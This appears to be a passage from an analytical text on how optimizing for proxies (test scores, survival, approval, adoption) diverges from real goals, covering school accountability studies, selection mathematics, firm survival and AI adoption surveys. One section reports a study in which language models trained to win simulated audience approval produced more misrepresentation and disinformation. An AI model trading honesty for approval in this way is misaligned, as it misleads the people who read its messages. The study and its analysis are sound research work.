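| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The state with the strongest incentive has the smallest gap, although a larger bonus would widen the gap in all three states. Comparing states would therefore make strong incentives look safe. Following one state as its bonus changes avoids this problem, provided the test stays the same.

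### Rating the pressure on 25 states

Few governments simply pay a fixed amount per point on a metric. In education, they may also close schools, replace principals, hold pupils back a year or publish results in the newspaper. *High-Stakes Testing and Student Achievement* (Nichols, Glass and Berliner, 2006) presents an unusually thorough attempt to put all these pressures on one scale, the Accountability Pressure Rating.

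Most earlier indices counted provisions in state law. Nichols and colleagues objected that a law doesn't show how much pressure people feel, since a state may have the power to fire teachers over test results and never use it. So the researchers compiled a portfolio for each of 25 states, with an essay on the history of the state's testing, a worksheet listing rewards and sanctions with notes on how the state had used them, and a selection of newspaper stories.

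The team then asked education students, nearly all graduates, to read two portfolios and decide which state was under more pressure and by how much. Reading a pair took one to three hours. Twenty-five states make 300 possible pairs, and the team collected 346 judgments from an estimated 250 people, although the paper's abstract gives the number of people as over 300. A least-squares calculation turned the judgments into a score for each state, which is in effect its average margin over all the others. Kentucky scored lowest, at 0.54, and Texas highest, at 4.78.

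Deciding which of two states is under more pressure is easier than giving either a score out of five, and most of the judges the team asked felt confident in their choice. To check the ratings, two experts independently scored all 25 portfolios. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with one expert's scores and 0.63 with the other's, both higher than the correlation between the two experts (0.57).

Only one person judged most of the 300 pairs, which received 346 judgments in total, so the ratings give little idea of how far two readers would differ. Kentucky's place at the bottom is odd, since both experts gave it 3 out of 5 and it scored 4 on one widely used index of state laws. The newspaper stories could also make the axis less independent. If a story described teachers abandoning lessons for test practice, a judge who took it into account would be rating part of the gap.

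The older indices can agree much less. Nichols and colleagues compared several of them and found correlations from 0.118 to 0.926. The highest is between two versions of the same index, by the education researchers Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb, and the highest between indices by different teams is 0.663. Carnoy and Loeb were unsure about four states and gave each two ratings. New York got a 5 in one version and a 2 in the other. A team at Boston College had sorted states into nine categories by the severity of consequences for pupils and for schools. Nichols and colleagues turned those categories into numbers in two reasonable ways, and the two sets of numbers correlated at only 0.561.

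These disagreements change the order of the states, so switching from one index to another does more than relabel the axis.

### Pressure and the national test

Nichols and colleagues compared their pressure ratings with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the audit test. Between 1996 and 2000, the share of eighth graders who reached at least the "basic" level in mathematics increased more in states under more pressure (correlation 0.446). With 25 states, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

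States can exclude some pupils with disabilities or limited English from the national test, and excluding more weak pupils raises the average. Holding exclusion rates constant reduced the correlation from 0.446 to 0.026. The 0.026 may be a mistake. Exclusion rates could remove nearly all of the correlation only if they were closely related to the pressure ratings. The same adjustment should then have had a large effect on the correlation between pressure and average score gains, but it only reduced it from 0.372 to 0.320.

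Nichols and colleagues also asked whether increases in pressure came before increases in learning. One expert estimated the pressure on each state in every year from 1985 to 2004. For fourth-grade mathematics, changes in pressure were almost uncorrelated with later gains (between −0.07 and 0.16), but changes from 1992 to 1996 had a correlation of 0.57 with gains over the same four years. They put more weight on the delayed correlations, since causes come before effects. But a school can respond to a new bonus within a year, so the delayed correlations could miss some of the effect. The same-period correlation could also have another cause, because a state that is improving for other reasons may tighten its testing at the same time.

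The yearly ratings are also unreliable. In a check on five states, two readers rated North Carolina separately. One rated the pressure at 2 in 1990, rising in steps to 5 by 2003, while the other found none until 1996, when it jumped to 4. The gap could look gradual when plotted against the first reader's ratings and sudden when plotted against the second's.

*Test-Based Accountability* (Loveless, Costrell and Cuban, 2005) reports a larger effect from Carnoy and Loeb, who found that moving two steps up their index was associated with about half a standard deviation more improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, even after they allowed for exclusions. Nichols and colleagues repeated that analysis with their own ratings and found no significant effect of pressure. But they lacked Carnoy and Loeb's full data, and they fitted twelve explanatory variables to 25 states, which leaves little chance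 of detecting a moderate effect.

The result also depends on which pupils are compared. In a 2004 analysis, Henry Braun found larger eighth-grade mathematics gains in high-stakes states than in others, regardless of exclusion rates. When he followed the same generation of pupils from fourth to eighth grade, the advantage largely disappeared.

Publicity may work almost as well as sanctions. According to Loveless and colleagues, Margaret Raymond and Eric Hanushek found that national test scores rose by 1.6% in states with accountability systems and 0.7% in states without them. Scores rose by 1.2% in states that only published school report cards, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1.6%. A measure of incentive strength that counted only money and sanctions would score those states at zero.

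Nichols, Glass and Berliner updated this work in *High-stakes Testing and Student Achievement* (2012), comparing the same ratings with national results up to 2009. The correlation between pressure and fourth-grade mathematics gains was −0.057 for 2003 to 2007 and −0.485 for 2005 to 2009. This could be the falling side of an overoptimization curve, but there are other explanations. The ratings date from 2004, and the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law passed two years earlier, was pushing every state towards similar testing rules. High-pressure states were also poorer on average, and the later correlation shrinks to −0.329 when the researchers remove the part of the rating that poverty predicts.

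All of these studies relate pressure to the target, but none plots the gap between gains on state tests and gains on the national test. A weak relationship between pressure and national test scores could accompany a large gap if state scores rose sharply, or no gap if they were flat. Nichols and colleagues write that scores rose on virtually all of the state tests of the late 1990s, probably through familiarity and test preparation, so the gap probably did widen. That doesn't show whether it widened more where pressure was higher. Jacob's comparison of state and national results measured the gap in several states, and Nichols and colleagues cite two studies from 2000 that are critical of the gains Texas reported, but one state can't show how the gap varies with pressure. An analyst could extend the comparison to all 25 states by putting the tests on a common scale and subtracting each state's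 national test gain from its gain on its own test.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

A bonus per point gives every school some reason to gain another point. Many schemes instead pay only when a school reaches a cut-off, so the reward for one more point varies between schools. It is the full bonus for a school one point below the cut-off and zero for a school far from it.

Suppose a school is $z$ points short of the pass mark, and passing is worth a prize $B$. With the cost function in the first example, gaining $z$ points costs at least $z^2/2$, so the school makes the effort only if $B$ is larger than this. A school one point short does nothing for a prize below 0.5. Just above 0.5, its score jumps by the full point while learning rises by 0.6, which opens a gap of 0.4 between them. Raising the prize further, even tenfold, has no additional effect.

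The gap therefore jumps at a prize of 0.5, and rescaling the prize axis does not remove the jump. Plotting the gap against KL distance would hide the jump, because the school's behaviour also jumps at that prize, from 0 to 0.5 nats.

Luck can smooth out the response. If the school can't be sure of its score, another unit of effort always raises its chance of passing a little. Let the luck follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and density $\varphi$. For a school that cares only about its average winnings, the best planned gain $p$ satisfies

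$$\frac{B}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{p-z}{\sigma}\right) = p$$

Solving for $B$ shows that the prize rises steadily with $p$ only if $p^2 - zp + \sigma^2$ is always positive, which requires $\sigma > z/2$. The jump therefore disappears only when the standard deviation of luck is more than half the school's distance from the mark. Loveless and colleagues describe work by Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger showing that small schools' scores vary more than large schools'. Small schools should therefore respond more smoothly to a pass mark, but they will also win or lose the prize by luck more often.

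If schools are spread evenly below the mark, a prize of $B$ leads every school within $\sqrt{2B}$ points of the mark to reach it. Each of these schools contributes a gap of 0.4 times its original distance from the mark, so the state's total gap is proportional to $B$, even though each school's own gap appears in a single jump.

Florida's school grading scheme had a sharp cut-off. A school received an F if it failed reading, writing and mathematics, and it could escape the F by passing any one of them. After two Fs in a row, its pupils qualified for vouchers to move to another school. Loveless and colleagues recount that 78 schools went into the 2000 tests with a first F. All 78 passed writing, which educators considered the quickest subject to improve, and 57% also did better in at least one other subject. The four schools graded F in 2000 also escaped through writing a year later. A 2004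 study found that schools labelled as failing had spent an inordinate amount of time on writing.

Some of these schools would have recovered anyway, since a very low score is often partly bad luck. But the fact that all 78 recovered in the same subject is strong evidence that they aimed for the easiest way over the threshold. It isn't evidence of a gap, because nobody in this account tested the pupils' writing separately, and Loveless and colleagues note that those pupils may have needed writing most.

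Economists disagree about when pay should depend on a cut-off. Palomino and Prat (*Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, 2002) find that under general conditions the best contract pays a fund manager a fixed sum whenever returns pass a threshold, even though the manager controls how risky the portfolio is. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, 2018) study workers who can freely add random variation to their results. If those workers are indifferent to risk and the employer can't fine them for bad results, the best contract makes pay rise linearly with results.

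Suppose a school is one point below the score needed to win a prize, and it can adopt a teaching method that is equally likely to raise or lower its score by one point. The method doesn't change the school's expected score, but it gives the school an even chance of winning the prize. Under a bonus per point, the school would gain nothing on average from adopting the method.

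## Selection strength

Selection strength is how much an actor's survival or growth depends on its proxy score. Selection, such as closing low-scoring schools, raises the average score without changing the schools that remain, whereas bonuses and prizes raise scores by changing what schools do.

Real school closures usually combine selection with an incentive, because teachers at the schools that stay open know theirs could be next. A state that closes 1% of its schools a year barely changes the mix of schools, but it may frighten teachers at the other 99% into drilling students for the test. Selection is easier to measure than the incentive because an analyst can use records to list the schools that closed, shrank or grew and look up their scores.

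### How breeders measure selection

Animal breeders have long had to measure selection. If a farmer breeds only from the best milkers, the selection differential is their average yield minus the average yield of the whole herd. Dividing it by the standard deviation of yield gives the selection intensity, which has no units, so a breeder can compare selection for milk with selection for wool.

If scores follow a bell curve and only the top fraction $p$ remains, the intensity is

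$$i = \frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

where $z$ is the cut-off in standard deviations from the average and $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve there. When a state closes the bottom half of its schools, the cut-off is at the average, so $z = 0$, $\varphi(z) = 0.399$ and $i = 0.80$. If school scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the state's average rises by 8 points.

### The Price equation

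Selection is often less tidy than a cut-off. Some schools grow and others shrink, while all of them change a little. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 splits the change in any average into the two parts. For a trait $z$, such as a school's score, and a growth factor $w$, which is next year's size divided by this year's,

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

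The first term, selection, is the change in the average that comes from actors with a high $z$ growing faster than others. The second is the average change in $z$ within actors, with more weight on the ones that grew.

Suppose Ashgrove, Birch Lane and Canal Street each have 100 pupils and averaged 50 on both tests before the bonus. Afterwards they average 50, 52 and 60 on the state test and 50, 52 and 50 on the audit test. Parents then read the state scores in the newspaper and move their children. Ashgrove shrinks to 50 pupils, Birch Lane stays at 100 and Canal Street grows to 150. If pupils who move do as well as their new classmates, the average state score rises from 54 to 55.7, while the average audit score stays at 50.7. The gap widens by 1.7 points although no school's average has changed on either test.

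The first term gives the same result. The growth factors are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and their covariance is 1.7 with the state score and zero with the audit score. The gap grows by the difference, 1.7, so selection widens the gap only when the actors that grow are those whose proxy most exceeds their audit score.

Suppose Canal Street also gains three more points that year by drilling harder. The second term is then 1.5 points, because half of all pupils now attend Canal Street. It would have been 1 point if nobody had moved, so selection has made the effect of drilling on the state average 50% larger.

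The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any data and can't be used to tell why high-scoring schools grew. A new housing estate next to Canal Street would produce the same numbers as parents choosing schools by score.

### From survivors to nats

Selection converts to KL distance more simply than anything else in this comparison of measures. Suppose a state has 1,000 schools of equal size and closes all but the top 100. Each remaining school made up a thousandth of the system and now makes up a hundredth, so its share is ten times larger. KL distance is the average logarithm of that ratio over the new population, and every survivor has the same ratio. The distance is therefore $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats. Keeping a fraction $p$ multiplies every survivor's share by $1/p$, so

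$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\ln p$$

The last column of the table uses the bell-curve model of incentives, in which shifting everybody by $x$ standard deviations costs $x^2/2$ nats.

| Method | KL distance in nats | Rise in average score, in standard deviations | Rise if an incentive shifted everybody by the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 50% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Keep the top 10% | 2.30 | 1.75 | 2.15 |
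| Keep the top 1% | 4.61 | 2.67 | 3.03 |
| Best of 100 draws | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |

Taking the best of 100 random draws shifts the distribution by almost one nat less than keeping the top 1% of the population. The best draw falls outside that top 1% about 37% of the time, so best-of-100 selects slightly less sharply than the cut-off.

Selection strength includes the growth and shrinkage of schools as well as closures. When Ashgrove halved and Canal Street grew by half, the distribution of pupils over the three schools moved 0.09 nats. Closures move the distribution by at most 0.05 nats a year in Eastmoor, the invented state that closes 5% of its schools each year, and by at most 0.01 nats a year in Fenwick, which closes 1%.

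With a common unit, an analyst no longer has to guess how many dollars of bonus equal one percentage point of closures. But the conversion is incomplete, because it leaves out the effect of the fear that closures cause, and the table shows that the same number of nats raises the score more through an incentive than through a cut-off.

### When rounds add up

If a state closes the bottom half of its schools every year, what replaces the closed schools determines whether each round of closures adds 0.69 nats.

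If every new school copies a survivor exactly, the selection from each round adds up. Three rounds leave only practices from the top eighth of the original range, and $-\ln(1/8)$ is three times the 0.69 from one round. If the new schools start from scratch, with scores drawn from the original range, most score below the survivors and close the next year. The schools left after $k$ rounds then come from the top $1/(k+1)$ of the original range. If the scores are pure luck, last year's survivors do no better than other schools this year, and the state's lasting practices don't change.

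| Rounds of closing the bottom half | New schools copy survivors | New schools start from scratch | Scores are pure luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.93 | 2.40 | 0 |

The figures measure, in nats, the KL divergence of the surviving schools' lasting practices from the original distribution. After ten years, the same closure policy has produced anywhere from no selection to as much as best-of-n with several thousand draws. To estimate selection strength, the analyst therefore has to know whether schools copy each other as well as how many have closed.

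Scores usually depend partly on luck. If half the variance in school scores comes from lasting practices and half from luck, closing the bottom half of schools by score still moves the distribution of schools by 0.69 nats. But the distribution of lasting practices moves by only 0.19 nats, exactly the figure for best-of-two selection ($\log 2 - 1/2$), because some schools with good practices are unlucky and close, while some with poor practices survive. In the extreme case where a state closes half its schools by lottery, the distribution of practices doesn't move at all.

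Breeders handle noise and copying with one number, heritability, usually written $h^2$. If $S$ is the selection differential among the parents, the next generation's average moves by

$$R = h^2 S$$

If copying is perfect and half the variance in scores comes from luck, $h^2$ is 0.5, and only half of the rise in score lasts into the next year. The same ratio of variances predicts how much pupils with top marks have really learned. But the part of a school's rise that lasts may come from drilling rather than learning. Drilling is at least as easy to hand on as good teaching, since a new head teacher can buy the same drill booklet.

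### How hard markets select

Markets do not remove the bottom half of firms each year, and selection in them is much weaker than in these examples. The first difficulty is identifying which measure of performance determines survival. Economists long measured a plant's productivity by its revenue per unit of input, because statistics offices rarely record prices. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2005) studied industries that do report prices and quantities separately. Physically efficient plants tended to charge lower prices, while plants with high revenue productivity tended to charge higher ones. A plant can survive because it produces more cheaply or because customers will pay more for its goods. The revenue measure mixed these two factors and understated the effect of each on survival. It also made young plants look less efficient than they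 were, because they charge less than established ones.

If the target is efficient production, revenue is a proxy that also rises with strong demand and market power. The economists' result means that market selection acts on efficiency as well as on these other factors, and revenue data alone can't separate them.

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) examined how closely firms' growth follows productivity, using data on 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. It first split each industry's productivity growth, much as the Price equation does, into change within firms and movement of jobs between firms. In the median industry, movement towards more productive firms accounted for only 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany.

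They then found that productivity explained a median of 19% of the variation in firms' sales growth in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the United States and 14% in Britain. Nearly all of that came from changes in productivity, while the level of a firm's productivity explained almost nothing. A firm that became 1% more productive grew about 0.2 percentage points faster that year, but the growth advantage then disappeared even if the firm kept its productivity lead.

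These figures probably overstate selection, because they don't account for factors such as research spending that are likely to raise both productivity and growth. An older study of Italian and French firms, *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), found that growth was at most weakly related to either productivity or profitability.

The Price equation gives a rough selection intensity for the 2015 results. The yearly selection differential, in standard deviations of the trait, is the correlation between growth and the trait times the standard deviation of growth rates. In France, sales growth had a standard deviation of about 20% and productivity explained 19% of its variance, so the correlation is about 0.44 and the intensity is about 0.09 a year. In Britain, where growth rates varied twice as much, the intensity is about 0.15. Closing the bottom half of all firms each year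 would give 0.80. In nats, selection is about 0.004 a year in France and 0.011 in Britain, so decades of it would amount to less than picking the best of three random draws. These figures are for selection on the mix of productivity measures that best predicts growth, which is mostly the latest change in productivity, and selection on the level of productivity is close to zero.

### An upper bound from exit rates

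The 2015 study measures growth and can't distinguish a bankrupt firm from one that stopped filing accounts. Exit needs to be treated separately, and the formula $-\ln p$ gives a limit that is quick to calculate.

Dosi and colleagues cite earlier research in which about half of new firms died within five years. Suppose every firm that died was in the worst half on some proxy, such as profit. Selection by exit would then have moved the population of new firms by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, in five years. That is 0.14 nats a year, at a yearly death rate of about 13%. This is the strongest selection possible at that death rate, and five years of it slightly exceeds best-of-four, which gives 0.64 nats. In the worked example from the laboratory curves, the target peaked at 6.25 nats. Selection at this rate would take 45 years to reach that peak, even if every replacement copied a survivor perfectly.

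The true figure must be far lower, because firms also close for reasons unrelated to fitness, such as an owner retiring or a bridge closing. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, found that among new American firms, the more productive were more likely to survive. Relative profitability had no significant effect on survival, so if profit is the proxy, they detected roughly no selection by exit. Fitness on either measure explained only a modest part of the variation in exits.

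The bound leaves out differences in growth among surviving firms, which add selection, though probably only a little, judging by the growth figures. It also leaves out copying, because firms imitate successful rivals without anybody going out of business. A bank that adopts a competitor's sales quotas changes its behaviour in a week, and death rates don't measure that change.

### A model of competition on a proxy

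Does slow selection eventually do as much damage as stronger pressure? *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) presents a simulation that combines selection with individual motives. The simulation grew out of a model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, in which laboratories compete on publications and sloppy methods take over even though no scientist decides to be sloppy.

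The simulation has 100 agents, who might be scientists or schools. Each has a practice, which is a mix of activities lying somewhere between purely serving the goal and purely serving the proxy. An angle between the two directions sets the quality of the proxy. At 45 degrees, the standard case, an agent who works only for the proxy still produces 0.7 units of the goal per unit of effort. (This is the same quantity as $f\cdot g$ in the model of teachers' bonuses.)

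In each step, agents first choose how hard to work. They dislike effort, care whether they are above or below a survival threshold, and may also care about the goal itself. Slightly imperfect copies of randomly chosen winners then replace some of the agents below the threshold.

Selection strength depends on two numbers. The first is competition, $c$, the share of agents that fall below the threshold and so risk removal. The second is the chance that each of these agents is removed in a given step, which is 10% in the standard case. At that rate, about 9% of agents are removed per step at $c = 0.9$ and 1% at $c = 0.1$.

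Over the first 100 steps, the average practice drifts towards the proxy at a speed proportional to $c$. Some competition helps, because it makes agents work harder and keeps talented ones in place. When agents have no personal commitment to the goal, the proxy and the goal both peak at about $c = 0.6$. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports the same experiment with agents who do care about the goal. In that version, the goal stopped improving at about $c = 0.4$, while the proxy kept rising until about $c = 0.6$.

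In the long run, however, over 10,000 steps, the average practice settled before it reached the pure proxy, at a similar place for every level of competition. Stronger competition only got it there sooner. Where it settled depended instead on the quality of the proxy and how much agents cared about the goal. If agents did not care about the goal, nothing would keep practices from reaching the pure proxy.

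So in this model, how corruption varies with selection strength $c$ depends on when it is measured. Corruption rises gradually with $c$ after 100 steps, but after 10,000 steps the curve is nearly flat, and an analyst would conclude from it that selection strength has no effect. Effort still varies with $c$ in the long run, though, and the goal does best at a mild $c$ of about 0.2.

The averages also change more smoothly than individual agents' behavior. An agent slightly below the threshold either works harder to cross it or gives up to save effort, so the population splits into two groups. When competition is fierce, the agents whose practices best serve the goal are the most likely to give up, even when they are talented.

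How much of this applies to a real society is unclear. The model's steps don't correspond to a known length of time, and nobody knows which angle fits schools or firms. The model's conclusion about speed also depends on practices spreading by copying. When Braganza let agents choose their practices as well as their effort, the system settled almost at once, and neither competition nor the removal rate affected the speed much. In that version, agents who cared about the goal ended up about twice as far from the pure proxy. If real professions keep changing before they settle, as the earlier paper suggests they might, the short-run results are more useful.

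### Language models that compete for an audience

Selection works much faster on text than on firms, because a program can write, judge and discard a message in seconds. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such selection affects honesty in three simulated markets. Two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

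For each of 1,024 products, candidates or stories, the model wrote two messages. Another language model played twenty simulated people, each with a short biography, who read both messages and chose one. The researchers kept the message that the majority preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of the messages.

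The proxy is audience approval. A third language model audited messages on new products, candidates and stories for misrepresentation, populism, disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. It scored the models before and after training, so any change in score reflects a change in behaviour. In the text feedback results below, the gain in win rate is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model's win rate was against its untrained version.

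| Harm | Qwen, gain in win rate | Qwen, harmful messages | Llama, gain in win rate | Llama, harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | +3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | +4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
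| Unsafe encouragement on social media | +7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | +2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten cases, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The tenth is a large exception, since Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more often. In one sales example, the untrained model made no claim about a watch case's material, while the trained one advertised silicone, which the product description doesn't mention.

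Percentages make some of these changes look bigger than they are. The paper's abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is a rise from about 17 messages in 1,024 to about 49. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama with text feedback and the second from Qwen under the simpler training.

The selection in this experiment is weak by laboratory standards. Keeping the better of two messages amounts to 0.19 nats of selection if the audience ranks messages consistently. Training may move the model further than that in ways unrelated to winning, so the comparison with the untrained model is hard to interpret. El and Zou show that the trained models are less honest, but some of the change could come from training itself rather than selection. A model trained on a randomly chosen message from each pair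 would be a better comparison.

The results also depend on the audience. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of with biographies, text feedback raised the win rate more on average in all three markets. Populism and misrepresentation still rose by 19% and 18% on average, and disinformation on social media rose by 9%, but disinformation in elections didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Four of the five harms had a smaller average rise than with biographies, despite the larger gain in win rate.

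In 925 comparisons of sales pitches, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This gives some support to using simulated approval as a proxy for real approval, but nobody has repeated the training with human audiences. The researchers point out that real people can check facts and might punish a false claim that a simulated reader accepts.

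The experiment measures harm at only two levels of selection pressure, before selection and after one round of it, so it can't show whether harm grows steadily or suddenly. Testing that would require running the same setup with four, eight and sixteen messages per product instead of two, or with several consecutive rounds of training, and repeating the audit each time.

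## Adoption share

El and Zou trained one model at a time, as if a single seller had started optimizing for approval. The effect on a whole market also depends on how many sellers do the same. Adoption share is the fraction of actors, decisions or transactions that optimize for the proxy. Governments already run surveys that come close to measuring adoption share, but they run none for KL distance.

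### A share of what?

Assad, Clark and colleagues report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021) that two petrol brands, Aral and Shell, have a little over 25% of Germany's stations but sell 41% of its fuel. Suppose only those two brands used software to set prices, and their stations changed prices three times as often as others. Adoption would then be about 25% of stations, 41% of litres and 50% of price changes. An analyst who wants to know what drivers pay needs the share of litres, and one who wants to know how often software makes the pricing decision needs the share of price changes.

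Survey estimates of AI use in American business vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, adds a fourth figure from the same months.

| What the share counts | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | Firms | 18% |
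| The same, with each firm weighted by its employees | Firms | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | Workers | 41% |
| Workers who used it every day last week | Workers | 12% |
| Workers at firms that use language models | Executives | 54% |
| Workers at firms that use any AI | Executives | 78% |

Part of the difference comes from whether adoption is weighted by firm or by employment. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but have 56% of the jobs. If all of them used AI and no other firms did, adoption would be 0.9% by firm and 56% by employment.

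Allen thinks differences in firm size between the samples probably explain a considerable share of the gap between 18% and 78%. The Census working paper suggests they explain less, because weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure only to 32%. Most of the remaining 46 points must come from something else. Allen's other candidates include question wording, firms that report only substantial use, and senior leaders who feel pressure to say they use AI.

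These figures are all correct, but an analyst who plots a gap against "AI adoption" could place the same month at 12% or 78%, depending on which one they use.

### A jump made by wording

The Census Bureau has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It originally asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", but in November 2025 it replaced those words with "in any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI had climbed gradually to about 10% under the old wording and was immediately 17% under the new wording.

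The increase came from the old question missing uses such as marketing, not from firms suddenly taking up AI. Among European firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales and only about 21% for production. If American firms followed the European pattern, the broader question should have produced an adoption share of 34% as early as the start of 2025. The actual share was half that, perhaps because the European survey names eight technologies, while the American one asks a single general question.

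Plotting a gap against this series would produce an artificial flat stretch. If the gap was 4 points both before and after the wording changed, the curve would be flat from 10% to 17%, and a reader might conclude that the metric could withstand more adoption in that range. Multiplying all the old figures by 1.7 wouldn't fix this, because the effect of the new wording varied by sector. Allen reports that it raised the figure by 47% for professional services and by 159% for manufacturing.

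Later readings on the broader question can be compared with each other for a while. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share of 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. By the first half of October, the share had reached 24.6%.

The wording changed again after an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) found that from 19 October the survey asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note giving the old name. The examples in the question also changed, from techniques such as machine learning to uses such as forecasting, pricing and customer service.

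IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "yes" fell to 24.2% in the first results after the change. The share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Excluding the firms that answered "do not know", adoption rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Whether adoption went up or down that fortnight therefore depends on how an analyst treats those firms. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase in "do not know" answers.

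### The S-curve

Even a perfectly measured share makes a gradual effect look sudden in time, because new practices tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A common model assumes that the odds of adoption, meaning adopters divided by non-adopters, grow by a constant factor each year. If $s_t$ is the share after $t$ years and the odds triple annually,

$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = 3^t\,\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}$$

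When people learn a practice from those who already use it, its adoption share grows slowly while there are few adopters to copy and again once few people have yet to adopt it.

Suppose a share $s$ of a state's schools use a drilling program, and the gap would be 20 points if every school used it. In the simplest case, drilling inflates each school's own scores whatever the others do, so the gap is proportional to $s$. At 1% adoption, it is 0.2 points. In another case, the harm appears only where two neighbouring rivals both adopt. If schools adopt independently, both schools in a pair adopt with probability $s^2$, so the gap at 1% adoption is 0.002 points.

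| Year | Share of schools | Gap if proportional to the share | Pairs in which both adopt | Gap if both must adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2 | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 8% | 1.7 | 0.7% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 21% | 4.3 | 4.6% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 45% | 9.0 | 20% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 71% | 14.2 | 50% | 10.1 |
| 6 | 88% | 17.6 | 78% | 15.5 |

The proportional gap barely moves for two years and then grows by about 5 points a year. It is linear in the adoption share, as the bonus scheme's gap was in dollars.

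The gap that arises only when two rivals have both adopted is curved on both axes. An official who checked in year three would find 21% of schools using the program and a gap of 0.9 points. Scaling that gap in proportion to adoption gives 4.3 points at full adoption, less than a quarter of the real figure. The gap grows smoothly, but each extra percentage point of adoption does more harm than the one before, because a new adopter is more likely to have a rival who has already adopted.

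The share of pairs in which both rivals have adopted equals the square of the adoption share only if rivals choose independently. At 20% adoption, independent choices put two adopters in 4% of pairs. If rivals always adopt together, the figure is 20%. If every adopter's rival holds out, it is zero, and it can stay at zero until half of all schools have adopted. All three cases can have the same adoption share, so an analyst who suspects that harm depends on rivals has to count the pairs in which both schools have adopted.

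Adoption is growing more slowly among American firms than in the table. On the broader Census question, the odds of adoption rose by about half between December 2025 and October 2026, or roughly 1.6-fold a year. On the old question, they grew about 1.75-fold in the year to September 2025. The two questions give similar growth but different levels, and the change of wording in November raised the measured odds about 1.8-fold, as much as a year of real growth.

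### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Petrol stations provide a real-world test of whether harm requires two adopters. A station's software is designed to increase profit, which in a competitive market is a rough proxy for serving drivers well. If prices rise while the fuel and service stay the same, the station's extra profit is a loss to drivers.

Germany requires petrol stations to report every price change, so Assad and colleagues had minute-by-minute prices for 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018. They had to infer from the stations' behaviour which ones used pricing software, because firms rarely reveal this (Assad, Clark and colleagues, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, 2022).

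The study measured how many times a day each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each marker, it tested every week as the possible date of a lasting change, or break, and kept the week with the strongest evidence. A station counted as an adopter of the pricing software if at least two of its three markers had breaks within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified. Most of the breaks came in mid-2017, when trade publications were announcing that the software had become widely available. Breaks arising by chance would have been spread over the three years.

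Comparing adopters with other stations would still mislead, because a well-managed station may be both quicker to buy the software and more profitable even without it. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption using the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can subsidize equipment and training, but it is unlikely to time this support to suit conditions at one station. When the researchers used the adoption rate of a randomly chosen brand instead, the effect disappeared, as expected.

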